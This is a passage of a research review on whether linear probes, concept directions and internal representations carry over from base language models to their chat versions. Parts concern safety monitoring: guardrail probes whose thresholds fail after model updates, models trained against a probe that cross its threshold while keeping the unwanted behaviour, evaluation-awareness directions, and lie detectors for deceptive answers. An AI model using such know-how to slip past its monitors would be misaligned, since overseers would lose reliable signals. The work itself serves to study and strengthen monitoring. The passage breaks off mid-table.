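Du and colleagues tested whether internal representations survive fine-tuning in released chat models. They copied activations from a true statement into the model's processing of a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and mapped how far this pushed the model towards TRUE at each layer and token position. They measured the effect as $\log[P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE})]$, averaged over many pairs of statements, and it was highest at the subject, the object and the last token.

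The base and instruct maps of Llama-3.1-8B also match closely on facts that appeared in post-training, with a correlation of 0.998 on a dataset of facts from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The results for Mistral-7B were similar except on negated Spanish translations, where the map of the version trained with SFT alone had a correlation of −0.08 with the base map. That version answered TRUE even to most false statements, so the method couldn't locate anything.

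The correlations may overstate how similar the maps are. The researchers rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and set everything in the lower half of the original range to zero, which hides small differences. Individual cells still differed by as much as 0.5. Two unrelated models could also have similar maps, because information about a city has to enter at the tokens that name it and reach the last token before the model answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and split the city statements the same way, so correlating their maps would give a baseline.

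Copying activations between models is a stricter test, and it worked much more reliably from base to chat than from chat to base. This asymmetry fits the idea that post-training kept the base model's representations and added to them. Copying would have worked in both directions if the representations were unchanged, and in neither if they had been replaced.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the base model marks a true statement with strength 1 along a direction $u$, and its later layers output TRUE if the strength along $u$ is at least 1. After post-training, the model marks a true statement with strength 0.5 along $u$ and 0.8 along a new direction $v$, and its later layers apply the same threshold to the sum. A base activation still works in the chat model because the later layers still read $u$, so the total is 1. A chat activation fails in the base model, which reads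 only the 0.5 along $u$.

In this example, the chat model can still read the old format but no longer writes it at full strength. If it still wrote the format at full strength, its activations should also work in the base model, unless the added part interfered with the base model's later layers. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence that the chat model still has the mechanism for reading the old representation, but weaker evidence that the representation survived intact. Du and colleagues present these results as plots without success rates, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to judge.

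### Attention heads behind sycophantic agreement

Post-training can also strengthen one part of an existing mechanism and leave the rest unchanged. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user suggests a wrong answer. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the suggestion, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the suggestion into the run with it. A score of 0 means that copying the head's output had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference for the right answer.

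Two groups of heads had an effect. Heads in layers 17 to 31 retrieve the answer, and they played the same role when the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion. Heads in earlier layers carry the user's opinion. Copying just the four strongest of these reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

The researchers then repeated the measurement on the base model:

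| | Opinion heads (early) | Retrieval heads (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads shared by both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, instruct against base | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the top ten, instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The base model already had both groups. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged and more than doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. Some of this doubling could be an artefact, because the researchers chose the ten heads that were strongest in the instruct model, and heads chosen this way tend to look weaker in any other measurement. But the correlation and slope don't depend on that choice. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spread of effects in the instruct model to the spread in the base model. This ratio is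 about 1.05 for the late heads and 2.0 for the early ones, as one would expect if post-training had amplified the early heads' effects.

The prompt format may explain part of the difference, because the base model received plain text while the instruct model received the same wording in a chat template. The comparison also used only questions that met the study's conditions in both models. One condition was that a stated opinion could lead the model to a wrong answer. The comparison therefore leaves out questions where an opinion misleads only the instruct model, and post-training may have changed more in those cases.

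These results support the claim that existing capabilities survive post-training. Post-training amplified a signal that enters several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and the late layers processed that signal much as they had before. The change isn't a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense, because a wrapper acts on the result of the old computation.

### Why similar activations don't prove a wrapper

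Even when the cosine similarity between base and chat activations is 0.995, the chat activation can have a component perpendicular to the base activation that is a tenth as long as the activation itself. That component could contain the answer to a problem the base model can't solve, or just a signal to refuse, and the cosine would be the same. Comparing weights has the same problem. DPO cut GPT-2's toxicity score by more than half, yet the similarities between the weights before and after training were above 0.99.

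A low cosine similarity doesn't refute the wrapper claim either, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, replacing every pair of coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(-x_2, x_1)$ would make the cosine between each activation vector and its rotated version exactly 0. Prakash and colleagues successfully copied head outputs between models, which makes such a rotation unlikely in the models they tested, but cosine similarity alone can't rule it out in general.

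Even a simple wrapper can change a model's activations a lot. If post-training added the same vector to every activation, and that vector was perpendicular to each activation and equally long, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations would fall to 0.71. A linear readout of the old capability would still work with only a new offset.

Similarity can still be useful as a first check. If activations are similar after correction for outliers, tools from the base model are more likely to work on the chat model, and experiments that copy activations between the models are easier to interpret. Finding out whether a capability survived requires testing whether the model can still use it and how quickly retraining restores it, compared with training a model that never had it.

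### Does post-training create new capabilities?

Critics argue that post-training does more than bring out what the base model already has. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a large amount of post-training. They argue that if the base model already had the knowledge and skills, a little training should be enough to reach maximum performance.

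Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that critics and defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis define its terms differently. A model can reach good performance with very little added information and still need much more to reach its best performance. They therefore measure the trade-off between program length and performance across the full range, and decline to name a point at which adaptation stops being superficial.

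One study offers some support to both sides. It compared checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B before pretraining, after pretraining and after post-training, on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Strong performance first became possible with the pretrained checkpoints, as the hypothesis predicts, but reaching the best performance with them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. With the post-trained checkpoints, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance.

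A gigabyte is a large addition to a model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a base model needs that much extra information to do a task well, it is misleading to say that it already had the full capability. However, the program lengths are only upper limits, because no method can compute the shortest possible program, and a much shorter one may exist.

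Studies of individual mechanisms are similarly ambiguous. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training develops new representations of knowledge, and Prakash and colleagues found about a hundred additional heads in the models that learned arithmetic. A defender of the wrapper claim can reply that the new representations carry old facts and that the additional heads do the same jobs as the original ones. Whether this counts as a new capability depends on whether capabilities are defined by what the model can do or by how it does it. An increase in accuracy from 66% to 82% is an improvement in an old capability, but part of the mechanism is new.

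The same problem arises for tasks that a base model almost never completes. If the base model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and the chat model solves it nine times in ten, the base model's rare success could come from a weak version of the same method or from a lucky guess. Counting successes can't distinguish the two. The dispute is sharpest for reasoning models, which developers train on such problems at length. Researchers could locate the components that the chat model uses to solve the problem and check whether they serve the same function in the base model when it succeeds. If they do, post-training made an existing method more reliable. If the base model has no such components and can't solve the problem even with good examples in the prompt, the case for a new capability is much stronger.

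## How a small change in activations moves a linear probe's score

A linear probe measures activations along one fixed direction, so it can stop working after post-training even if the model keeps the capability the probe was built to detect. Whether the probe fails depends on how far post-training moved the activations along that direction. The overall similarity between activations before and after post-training only loosely limits this movement.

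### The change in the score

If $h$ is the base model's activation and $h + \Delta$ is the chat model's activation for the same text, the probe's score before the final squeeze into a probability is

$$s^{\text{chat}} = w\cdot(h+\Delta) + b = s^{\text{base}} + w\cdot\Delta, \qquad w\cdot\Delta = \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. For activations of equal length, the cosine between them fixes the length of $\Delta$. It leaves $\varphi$ open, so the score can change by anything from $-\|w\|\|\Delta\|$ to $+\|w\|\|\Delta\|$.

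Moving an activation perpendicular to the probe's weight vector $w$ does not change the score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extend this to sets of probes and call the directions that affect none of the probes' scores the "probe-invisible subspace". If activations have 4,096 coordinates, this subspace has 4,086 dimensions for ten probes with linearly independent weight vectors.

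Many people standardise each coordinate before fitting a probe. Each entry of $w$ in the formula is then the fitted weight divided by that coordinate's standard deviation. A change in an outlier dimension with a large spread can therefore dominate the cosine similarity but hardly affect the probe's score. A much smaller change in a coordinate that barely varies can move the score more.

### A worked example

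Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates and length 64, and the cosine between the base and chat activations is 0.99. Then $\Delta$ has length $64\sqrt{2 \times 0.01}$, or about 9. Let $w$ have length 1, and let the average scores of the two classes be 2 apart, with the threshold halfway between them. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, the probe misclassifies 2.3% of examples in the base model.

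| Direction of $\Delta$ | Typical change in score | Errors in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random among all 4,096 dimensions | 0.14 | 2.7% |
| Random among 100 dimensions that include $w$ | 0.9 | 17% |
| Along $w$ | 9 | 50% |

If the change in activations, $\Delta$, points in a random direction, it typically moves the probe's score by the length of $\Delta$ divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, assuming the probe's weight vector $w$ has unit length. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of the length of $\Delta$, which has little effect on the probe's labels. If $\Delta$ points along $w$, the score moves by the full length of $\Delta$, which can push both classes to the same side of the threshold, so the probe gives every input the same label.

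The middle row may be closer to real fine-tuning, since nothing forces fine-tuning to spread its changes evenly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested probes on models that had been trained further after the probes were fitted. Rotating the activations back recovered about half of the drift. Full recovery required a correction that was not a rotation. Its rank was only about 16 to 64, which suggests that the harmful part of the change occupied few dimensions.

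In this example, an activation with an average score for its class is guaranteed to stay on the right side of the threshold only if $\Delta$ is shorter than 1, which requires a cosine above 0.9998. Most published values are far lower, but the probe may still work at those cosines. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96, from a preliminary run, between base models and models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. At 0.79, $\Delta$ is 65% as long as the activation. Probes trained on the base models to detect unsafe prompts still ranked prompts almost as well in the fine-tuned models.

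*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that the Procrustes distance between two sets of activations limits how much their best linear readouts can differ. This limit applies to readouts fitted separately to each model, not to an old probe reused unchanged. The paper also shows that CKA measures how well such readouts agree on average over many possible tasks, so they can agree poorly on one task even when CKA is high.

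### Three ways the scores can move

A probe can fail because its ranking of inputs gets worse or because its threshold is in the wrong place. AUC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how an idealised change of each kind affects four measurements.

| Change | Old probe's AUC | Error rates at the old threshold | New probe's AUC | Cosine between concept directions |
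|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input moves by the same vector | Same | Can change greatly | Same | 1 |
| The classes move closer together without turning | Falls | Change | Falls | 1 |
| The concept direction rotates | Falls | Change | Same | Below 1 |

If $\Delta$ is the same vector $\delta$ for every text, every score moves by $w\cdot\delta$ and the ranking of the texts stays the same. The shift doesn't affect the centred cosine or CKA either.

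Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how updating a model affects a safety filter. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model. Eight of their 18 main tests compared a base model with its instruct version, using plain text without a chat template. In seven of those eight, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. The AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones at any threshold, changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 tests.

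The largest increase was in Mistral-7B, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 40% to 79%. An equal shift in every prompt's score explains these numbers well. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, the original AUC of 0.917 would mean that their averages were 1.96 standard deviations apart. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would then increase the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% and the detection rate from 36% to 83%.

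Scores can also move down. When Mistral updated its instruct model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false-positive rate at the old threshold fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. To account for the new false-positive rates across updates, Shire and Kim needed both the shift in the average score and the change in the spread of the scores.

Scoring the same set of harmless prompts after each model update shows whether the probe's false-positive rate has left its target, and adjusting the threshold corrects it. This adjustment restored the target rate in all nine tests of the study's first phase, including the eight base–instruct comparisons.

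**A shift that differs by class.** Let $\delta_{\text{with}}$ and $\delta_{\text{without}}$ be the average of $\Delta$ over examples with and without the property. The distance between the two average scores changes by

$$w\cdot(\delta_{\text{with}} - \delta_{\text{without}})$$

and can grow or shrink. If it shrinks from 2 to 1 in the worked example, the AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.92, and even the best threshold misclassifies 16% of examples. Finding this out takes labelled examples, because one has to compute the old probe's AUC on the chat model. If $\Delta$ varies a lot within each class, the AUC also falls, because the scores spread out and overlap more.

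**A rotation of the concept direction.** In this special case, the classes stay as far apart as before, but along a different line. Tsatsos derives how much separation the old probe keeps if each class forms a round cloud of equal size. When the direction turns by $\theta$ away from the probe, the distance between the average scores shrinks to $\cos\theta$ of its former value and the spread stays the same. A rotation of 30° keeps 87% of the separation, and one of 60° keeps half. At 90° the probe no longer separates the classes, and beyond that it ranks them in the wrong order.

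A noticeable rotation may lower the AUC only slightly. In the worked example, a 30° rotation lowers it from 0.998 to 0.993. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in four model families, after both chat tuning and training on reasoning examples, and the base probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

Researchers can identify a rotation by training a new probe on the chat model. If the new probe works well and the old one doesn't, the information is still there along another direction. If both do badly, post-training has weakened the distinction or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

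One can often undo a rotation without new labels by running both models on the same texts and fitting a map from the chat activations back to the base activations, but the threshold may still be wrong. In Shire and Kim's tests, one common type of map kept the AUC close to its original level, but the false-positive rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases of each phase.

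### Why concept directions can differ when activations match

Anything the two classes share cancels out of a concept direction. By the definitions above,

$$v^{\text{chat}} = v^{\text{base}} + (\delta_{\text{with}} - \delta_{\text{without}})$$

The cosine between activations depends on the size of $\Delta$ relative to the whole activation, while the cosine between concept directions depends on how much $\Delta$ differs between the classes, relative to the length of $v$. The vector $v$ is usually much shorter than an activation.

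Suppose the two class averages share a component of length 64 and lie 1 unit on either side of it. If post-training rotates the line between them by 90°, the cosine between the old and new concept directions is 0, but each class average has moved only 1.4 units and has a cosine of 0.9998 with its old value. Conversely, adding the same long vector to every activation can greatly lower the cosine between old and new activations without changing the concept direction.

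Nabi calls the two quantities logically independent, although both changed substantially in Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning. New probes that separated mathematical from factual questions still reached an AUC of 1.00, but the task was easy, since a classifier using only word counts reached 0.99. Nabi didn't apply the old probe to the fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the information survived but not that the old probe would fail.

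Cosines between directions also need correction for outliers, because a coordinate that varies a lot can dominate the difference between class averages. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tsatsos got uncorrected cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the average cosine was 0.82 and hardly depended on the prompts.

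Comparing the weights of two trained probes is less informative still. If two coordinates both equal 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second can give identical outputs even though their weights are perpendicular. Tsatsos found cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 between the weights of probes trained separately on the base and reasoning models, and treats them as lower limits on the agreement. Tsatsos didn't measure a baseline, such as the cosine between two probes trained on different halves of the data from a single model.

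### What this predicts for reuse

Post-training changes activations in directions that lower its loss, and changes in other directions are incidental. If treating a concept differently wouldn't lower the loss, $\Delta$ should be roughly the same for both classes, and its component along the probe should be small or shared by both. The old probe should then still rank inputs well, although its threshold may need adjusting. Reusing the probe is least safe for concepts that post-training targeted. For example, developers train chat models to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, so moving the activations for the two classes in different directions can lower the loss.

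Training against a probe is the clearest case of targeting. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training models to lower a fixed probe's score moved their activations across the probe's threshold, but the models still showed the unwanted behaviour.

To test this prediction fairly, researchers would list the targeted and untargeted concepts before measuring anything, then compare how much of its original separation each old probe keeps. The prediction would be wrong if probes for targeted concepts kept as much separation as the others across several base–chat pairs, or if old probes for untargeted concepts often failed where new ones succeeded. A low cosine between probe directions or a shifted threshold would not refute it.

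*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) comes close to this test but gives mixed results. Duan trained probes for four properties on the chat models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after the models had been compressed or fine-tuned with LoRA. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to give safe refusals, and some taught them to remove personal information.

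| Property the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Tests in which AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% |
| Prompts that a model should refuse | 0.993 | 8% |

Probes for harmful prompts fit the prediction, since they lost accuracy mainly after safety training and only 0.017 of AUC after privacy training. The personal-information probes fit it less well. In a follow-up test they lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three kinds of fine-tuning, including safety training, though there was no obvious reason for it to affect them. The refusal probes are the clearest evidence against the prediction, because they stayed accurate even after training that targeted refusal.

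The refusal result is weaker than it looks, partly because the same fall in AUC can reflect different losses of separation between the classes, depending on the starting AUC. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the separation in standard deviations is $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A fall of 0.05 from 0.993 then requires losing about 35% of the separation, compared with 19% for the same fall from 0.848. The refusal probes therefore had to deteriorate much more to count as damaged.

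Duan trained new probes on a sample of the fine-tuned models' activations, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information the probes detect rather than erased it. But both models could already refuse harmful requests before the experiment, so further safety training may have had little left to change. A base model learning to refuse could change much more.

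## Which concept directions carry over from base to chat models

Duan's tests started from chat models, so they can't show what chat tuning does to a probe. Other studies have computed concept directions or trained probes on a base model and compared them with the chat version. Probes for true statements and for unsafe prompts kept nearly all their accuracy. A base model's refusal direction mostly failed in fully post-trained models, but the researchers used different prompt formats for the base and chat models, which may explain part of the failure.

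### True and false statements

Du and colleagues tested truthfulness with a mass-mean probe, a linear probe that uses a concept direction as its weights and has no offset. They took activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of each statement. Their six datasets cover cities and their countries, Spanish translations, inventors' home countries, animal classes, chemical symbols and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning the phrasing of its test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

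| Test dataset | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
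| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base probe was at most 2.3 points worse than the chat model's own probe and up to 3.8 points better. The largest loss, on animal classes, was about four of the 164 statements. On the Instruct model, the base probe averaged 93.2%, compared with 92.7% for the model's own probes. The base probe can do better because neither probe has seen the test dataset. Each direction probably mixes truth with quirks of its five training datasets, and the base model's mixture may happen to generalise better.

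On city statements, the base model's probe scored 95.9% on the Instruct model but only 81.1% on the base model itself, so true and false statements were easier to separate along the base model's direction after post-training. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tests truth probes across domains such as definitions, fiction and logic, reports that Qwen base models consistently outperformed their chat versions.

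The result held in Mistral-7B. Probes trained on the base model scored between 76.3% and 98.9% on the Instruct model, from 0.2 points below to 4.7 points above probes trained on the Instruct model itself. Du and colleagues left out the Mistral model trained with SFT alone because its performance on these datasets was no better than guessing. It is unclear whether they meant the model's answers or the probes. The same model had done well on most of the statements in their knowledge experiment, where the prompt included four solved examples. If the probes failed, leaving the model out may hide a case where the directions did not transfer.

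Without an offset, the probe's threshold is a score of zero. If the researchers first subtracted each model's average activation, they removed any uniform shift, so the accuracies wouldn't show whether a fixed threshold still works after post-training, as it failed to do for Shire and Kim's probes.

Du and colleagues plotted the cosines between the base and chat models' truthfulness directions and described them as high. To test whether the chat model still uses the base direction, they added it to the activations in layers 8 to 12 and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE to TRUE or the reverse, where 1 is the largest possible change. In the Llama Instruct model, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the model's own direction 0.62 to 0.88. The later layers therefore still responded to the base direction, which a probe's accuracy alone couldn't establish.

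### Unsafe prompts

A probe for unsafe prompts can succeed by detecting alarming words, so Tsatsos used XSTest, a dataset designed to prevent this. It has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words (such as a question about how to kill a Python process), and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' scores.

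| Base model | Angle between base and chat directions | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The base probe's AUC rose in three of the four chat models and barely fell in the fourth. Shire and Kim's results for harmful prompts agree with this. But a new probe's AUC was higher than the base probe's on every chat model, by 0.010 to 0.027. Chat tuning seems to have made safe and unsafe prompts easier to distinguish, and the base probe captured only part of that improvement. It kept 88% to 99% of the class separation that a new probe could find.

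Comparing the base probe's AUC before and after chat tuning can therefore hide how far it falls short of a new probe trained on the chat model. On prompts from OR-Bench, a second dataset that neither probe had trained on, the base probe for Qwen2.5-14B improved from 0.702 to 0.755 when Tsatsos moved it to the chat model, but a new probe reached 0.815. By the same conversion, the base probe had only about 77% of the new probe's separation.

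Tsatsos also ran a preliminary test on models trained from the same or similar base models by reinforcement learning alone. The safety directions of the base and trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The activations had hardly changed either, so this was a weak test of whether the directions carry over.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict attributes that chat models decline to discuss. The probes sometimes also worked on the chat versions, though less well for some types of entity.

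### Refusal and the prompt format

Du and colleagues' clearest negative result is that the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both chat models. To find each model's direction, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and several token positions and kept the most effective vector.

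They then added the directions to the activations on 100 harmless prompts and measured the share of responses that opened with a refusal.

| Chat model | Nothing added | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

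The base direction had a large effect only on the SFT model, where it caused more refusals than in the base model (0.59). Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be unusually prone to refusing, and that later preference training reduced this tendency in Instruct. The second suggestion is doubtful because different developers trained the two models separately from the same base model. Adding a random vector of the same length would show whether the SFT model starts refusing after almost any disturbance.

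The prompt formats also differed; the chat models received their official templates, while the base Llama model received a plain layout with the labels "User" and "Assistant". All three Llama directions came from layer 11, but the base model's came from the fourth-to-last token, the SFT model's from the second-to-last and Instruct's from the last. The low cosines are therefore between vectors from different tokens in different formats. The truthfulness directions, however, came from the same bare statements in every model.

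Tsatsos's results suggest that format matters a lot. His safety direction is also a difference between average activations on unsafe and safe prompts, and he measured it in the same base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. He gave both models identical raw text, and the angle between their directions was 24.2°, a cosine of 0.91. The two studies also differ in their prompts, in how they scaled the coordinates and in which tokens they used (Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt). But format and token position are the most obvious reasons for the large difference in their results.

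Differences in prompt format probably don't fully explain how well a direction carries over. Adding the SFT model's refusal direction to Instruct made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, even though the two models used different templates and their directions came from different token positions. In Qwen and Gemma, the base models received turn markers much like those in the chat templates, and the directions came from the same layer and token position in both versions. Even so, the base direction had only about 37% of the chat direction's effect in Qwen and 10% in Gemma.

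Vector length could account for some of the remaining gap, because Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. If harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in the base model, its vector is shorter and has less effect even if it points the right way. Scaling the vectors to the same length would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

One could measure the effect of format by computing Instruct's refusal direction twice, once with its own template and once with the plain labels. If the cosine between those two directions were as low as the cosine between the base and Instruct directions, the latter would not be evidence that training had changed refusal.

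A direction that fails to steer a model may still work as a probe. A probe works if harmful and harmless prompts score differently along the direction, whereas steering also requires later layers to respond to the direction by refusing, which a base model has had little training to do. Du and colleagues did not report how well the base refusal direction classifies prompts in the chat models.

### Explaining by analogy

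*From Geometry to Behavior*, a study from October 2026, examined a direction for explanation style in seven base–instruct pairs. In each model, the direction was the difference between the average last-token activations on prompts asking for a technical explanation and on prompts asking for an analogy, across 600 concepts. The study compared the base and instruct directions in two ways. The first was the highest cosine between any layer of the base model and any layer of the instruct model. The second was the cosine at the same layer in both models, using the layer where steering worked best in the instruct model.

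| Model | Possible layer pairs | Highest cosine over all pairs | Cosine at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 676 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,764 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,116 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,304 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The paper concludes from the highest cosines that fine-tuning preserved the direction in Qwen and reorganised it in Gemma. But when the base and chat models are compared at the same layer, the average cosine is lower for Qwen (0.34) than for Gemma (0.46).

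Taking the highest value biases the result upward, because adding pairs of layers can raise the maximum but never lower it. Chance alone has little effect, since the highest cosine among 4,096 pairs of random vectors with 5,120 coordinates would be only about 0.05. More importantly, the maximum can come from layers that have little to do with the concept. In the first few layers, which fine-tuning changes least, the direction may mostly reflect the different words in the two kinds of prompt. A maximum of 0.97 could then mean only that both models represent the words "technically" and "analogy" in the same way.

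The maximum is also of little use to someone who wants to reuse a probe, because they would have to know which layer of the chat model matches the layer they trained on. Finding the best match by this method requires the chat model's own direction, which takes the same labelled data as training a new probe.

The maximum of 0.30 for Llama is harder to explain, because the two versions' directions in the first layers should match almost perfectly if both read the same text. A possible cause is that only the instruct model received a chat template, which would give this comparison the same weakness as the refusal result.

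The study steered each model with its own direction and didn't apply base directions to instruct models. A language model judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Steered answers from the Gemma base models scored 1.36 to 1.88 at the best layer, while those from the Qwen base models scored 2.57 to 3.05. The paper attributes this difference to the instruction data in Qwen's pretraining. But the score also depended on how well answers addressed the question, and the Gemma base models scored only about 1.2 on that part in every condition. The results therefore don't show whether the directions didn't work or the models couldn't follow the prompt.

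*Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, a rough write-up from 2023, computed directions for behaviours such as sycophancy, agreeableness and power-seeking in Llama 2 7B. It did this by subtracting the activations at multiple-choice answers that don't show the behaviour from the activations at answers that do.

The cosine similarity between the base and chat directions was close to 1 in the first layers and then fell. For some behaviours, it rose again to about 0.9 near layer 11. Reporting only the highest value across layers would hide this dip, because that value would be close to 1. The write-up is mainly of historical interest because it didn't test whether the base directions could classify or steer anything in the chat model.

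### Evaluation awareness across training stages

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether a model represents the difference between a test and a conversation with a real user. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. For Olmo 3, they did this in the base model and after each stage of post-training (SFT, DPO and the final training for reasoning).

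| Model | Base against later stages | Later stages against one another |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.72 | At least 0.998 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.83 | At least 0.998 |

Nearly all of the change in direction had therefore happened by the end of SFT. The probe also got better at separating benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts during SFT, and improved little after that. A probe trained after SFT would probably keep working through the later stages, at least for this concept and these models.

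Heidari and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a base-model probe on a later model. In Tsatsos's simplified case, a base probe with a cosine of 0.72 to the chat model's own direction would keep 72% of that direction's separation between classes. If the chat model's direction had an AUC of 0.80, the base direction would have an AUC of about 0.73.

Directions can stay stable while their effects on the model change. Adding the direction made the models mention being tested more often, and this effect grew at every training stage, even though the direction barely changed after SFT. Later training must have changed how the rest of the network responds to it.

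### When the data changes as well

Changing the test data can reduce a probe's performance more than changing the model. When Tsatsos moved his probes from XSTest to OR-Bench on the same model, their AUC fell by 0.09 to 0.24. Moving them from the base model to the chat model changed it by at most 0.053 on either dataset. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

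Lie detectors are a more extreme example. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested them on several kinds of lies within individual chat models. One existing probe was trained on statements Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct made under honest and deceptive instructions. It had an AUC of 0.12 on a dataset in which the model denies knowing answers it does know, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

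Layer choice made a large difference. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well, but it still caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. The wording of the answers can also mislead a detector. Nearly all the lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, and checking whether an answer was a denial gave an AUC of 0.916. A base probe could therefore fail on a chat model's lies because the chat model words them differently, even if fine-tuning hasn't changed how the model represents a given text.

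A probe trained on the base model can fail on the chat model because post-training changed the representations or because the new text differs from the probe's training data. Running the probe on the same text in both models separates these causes. If it fails only on the chat model, post-training is responsible, and if it fails on both, the problem is the new data. Most transfer studies used identical text, which makes their results easier to interpret but less representative of practice, where a probe has to work on whatever the chat model receives and writes.

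### Do targeted concepts change the most?

The prediction from the previous section was that a base probe is least safe to reuse for concepts that post-training targets. The table lists the measured transfers, with separate columns for the angle between the base and chat directions and for how well the base direction worked in the chat model. A dash means there is no figure to report.

| Concept | Models | Cosine of base and chat directions | Base probe or direction in the chat model | Source |
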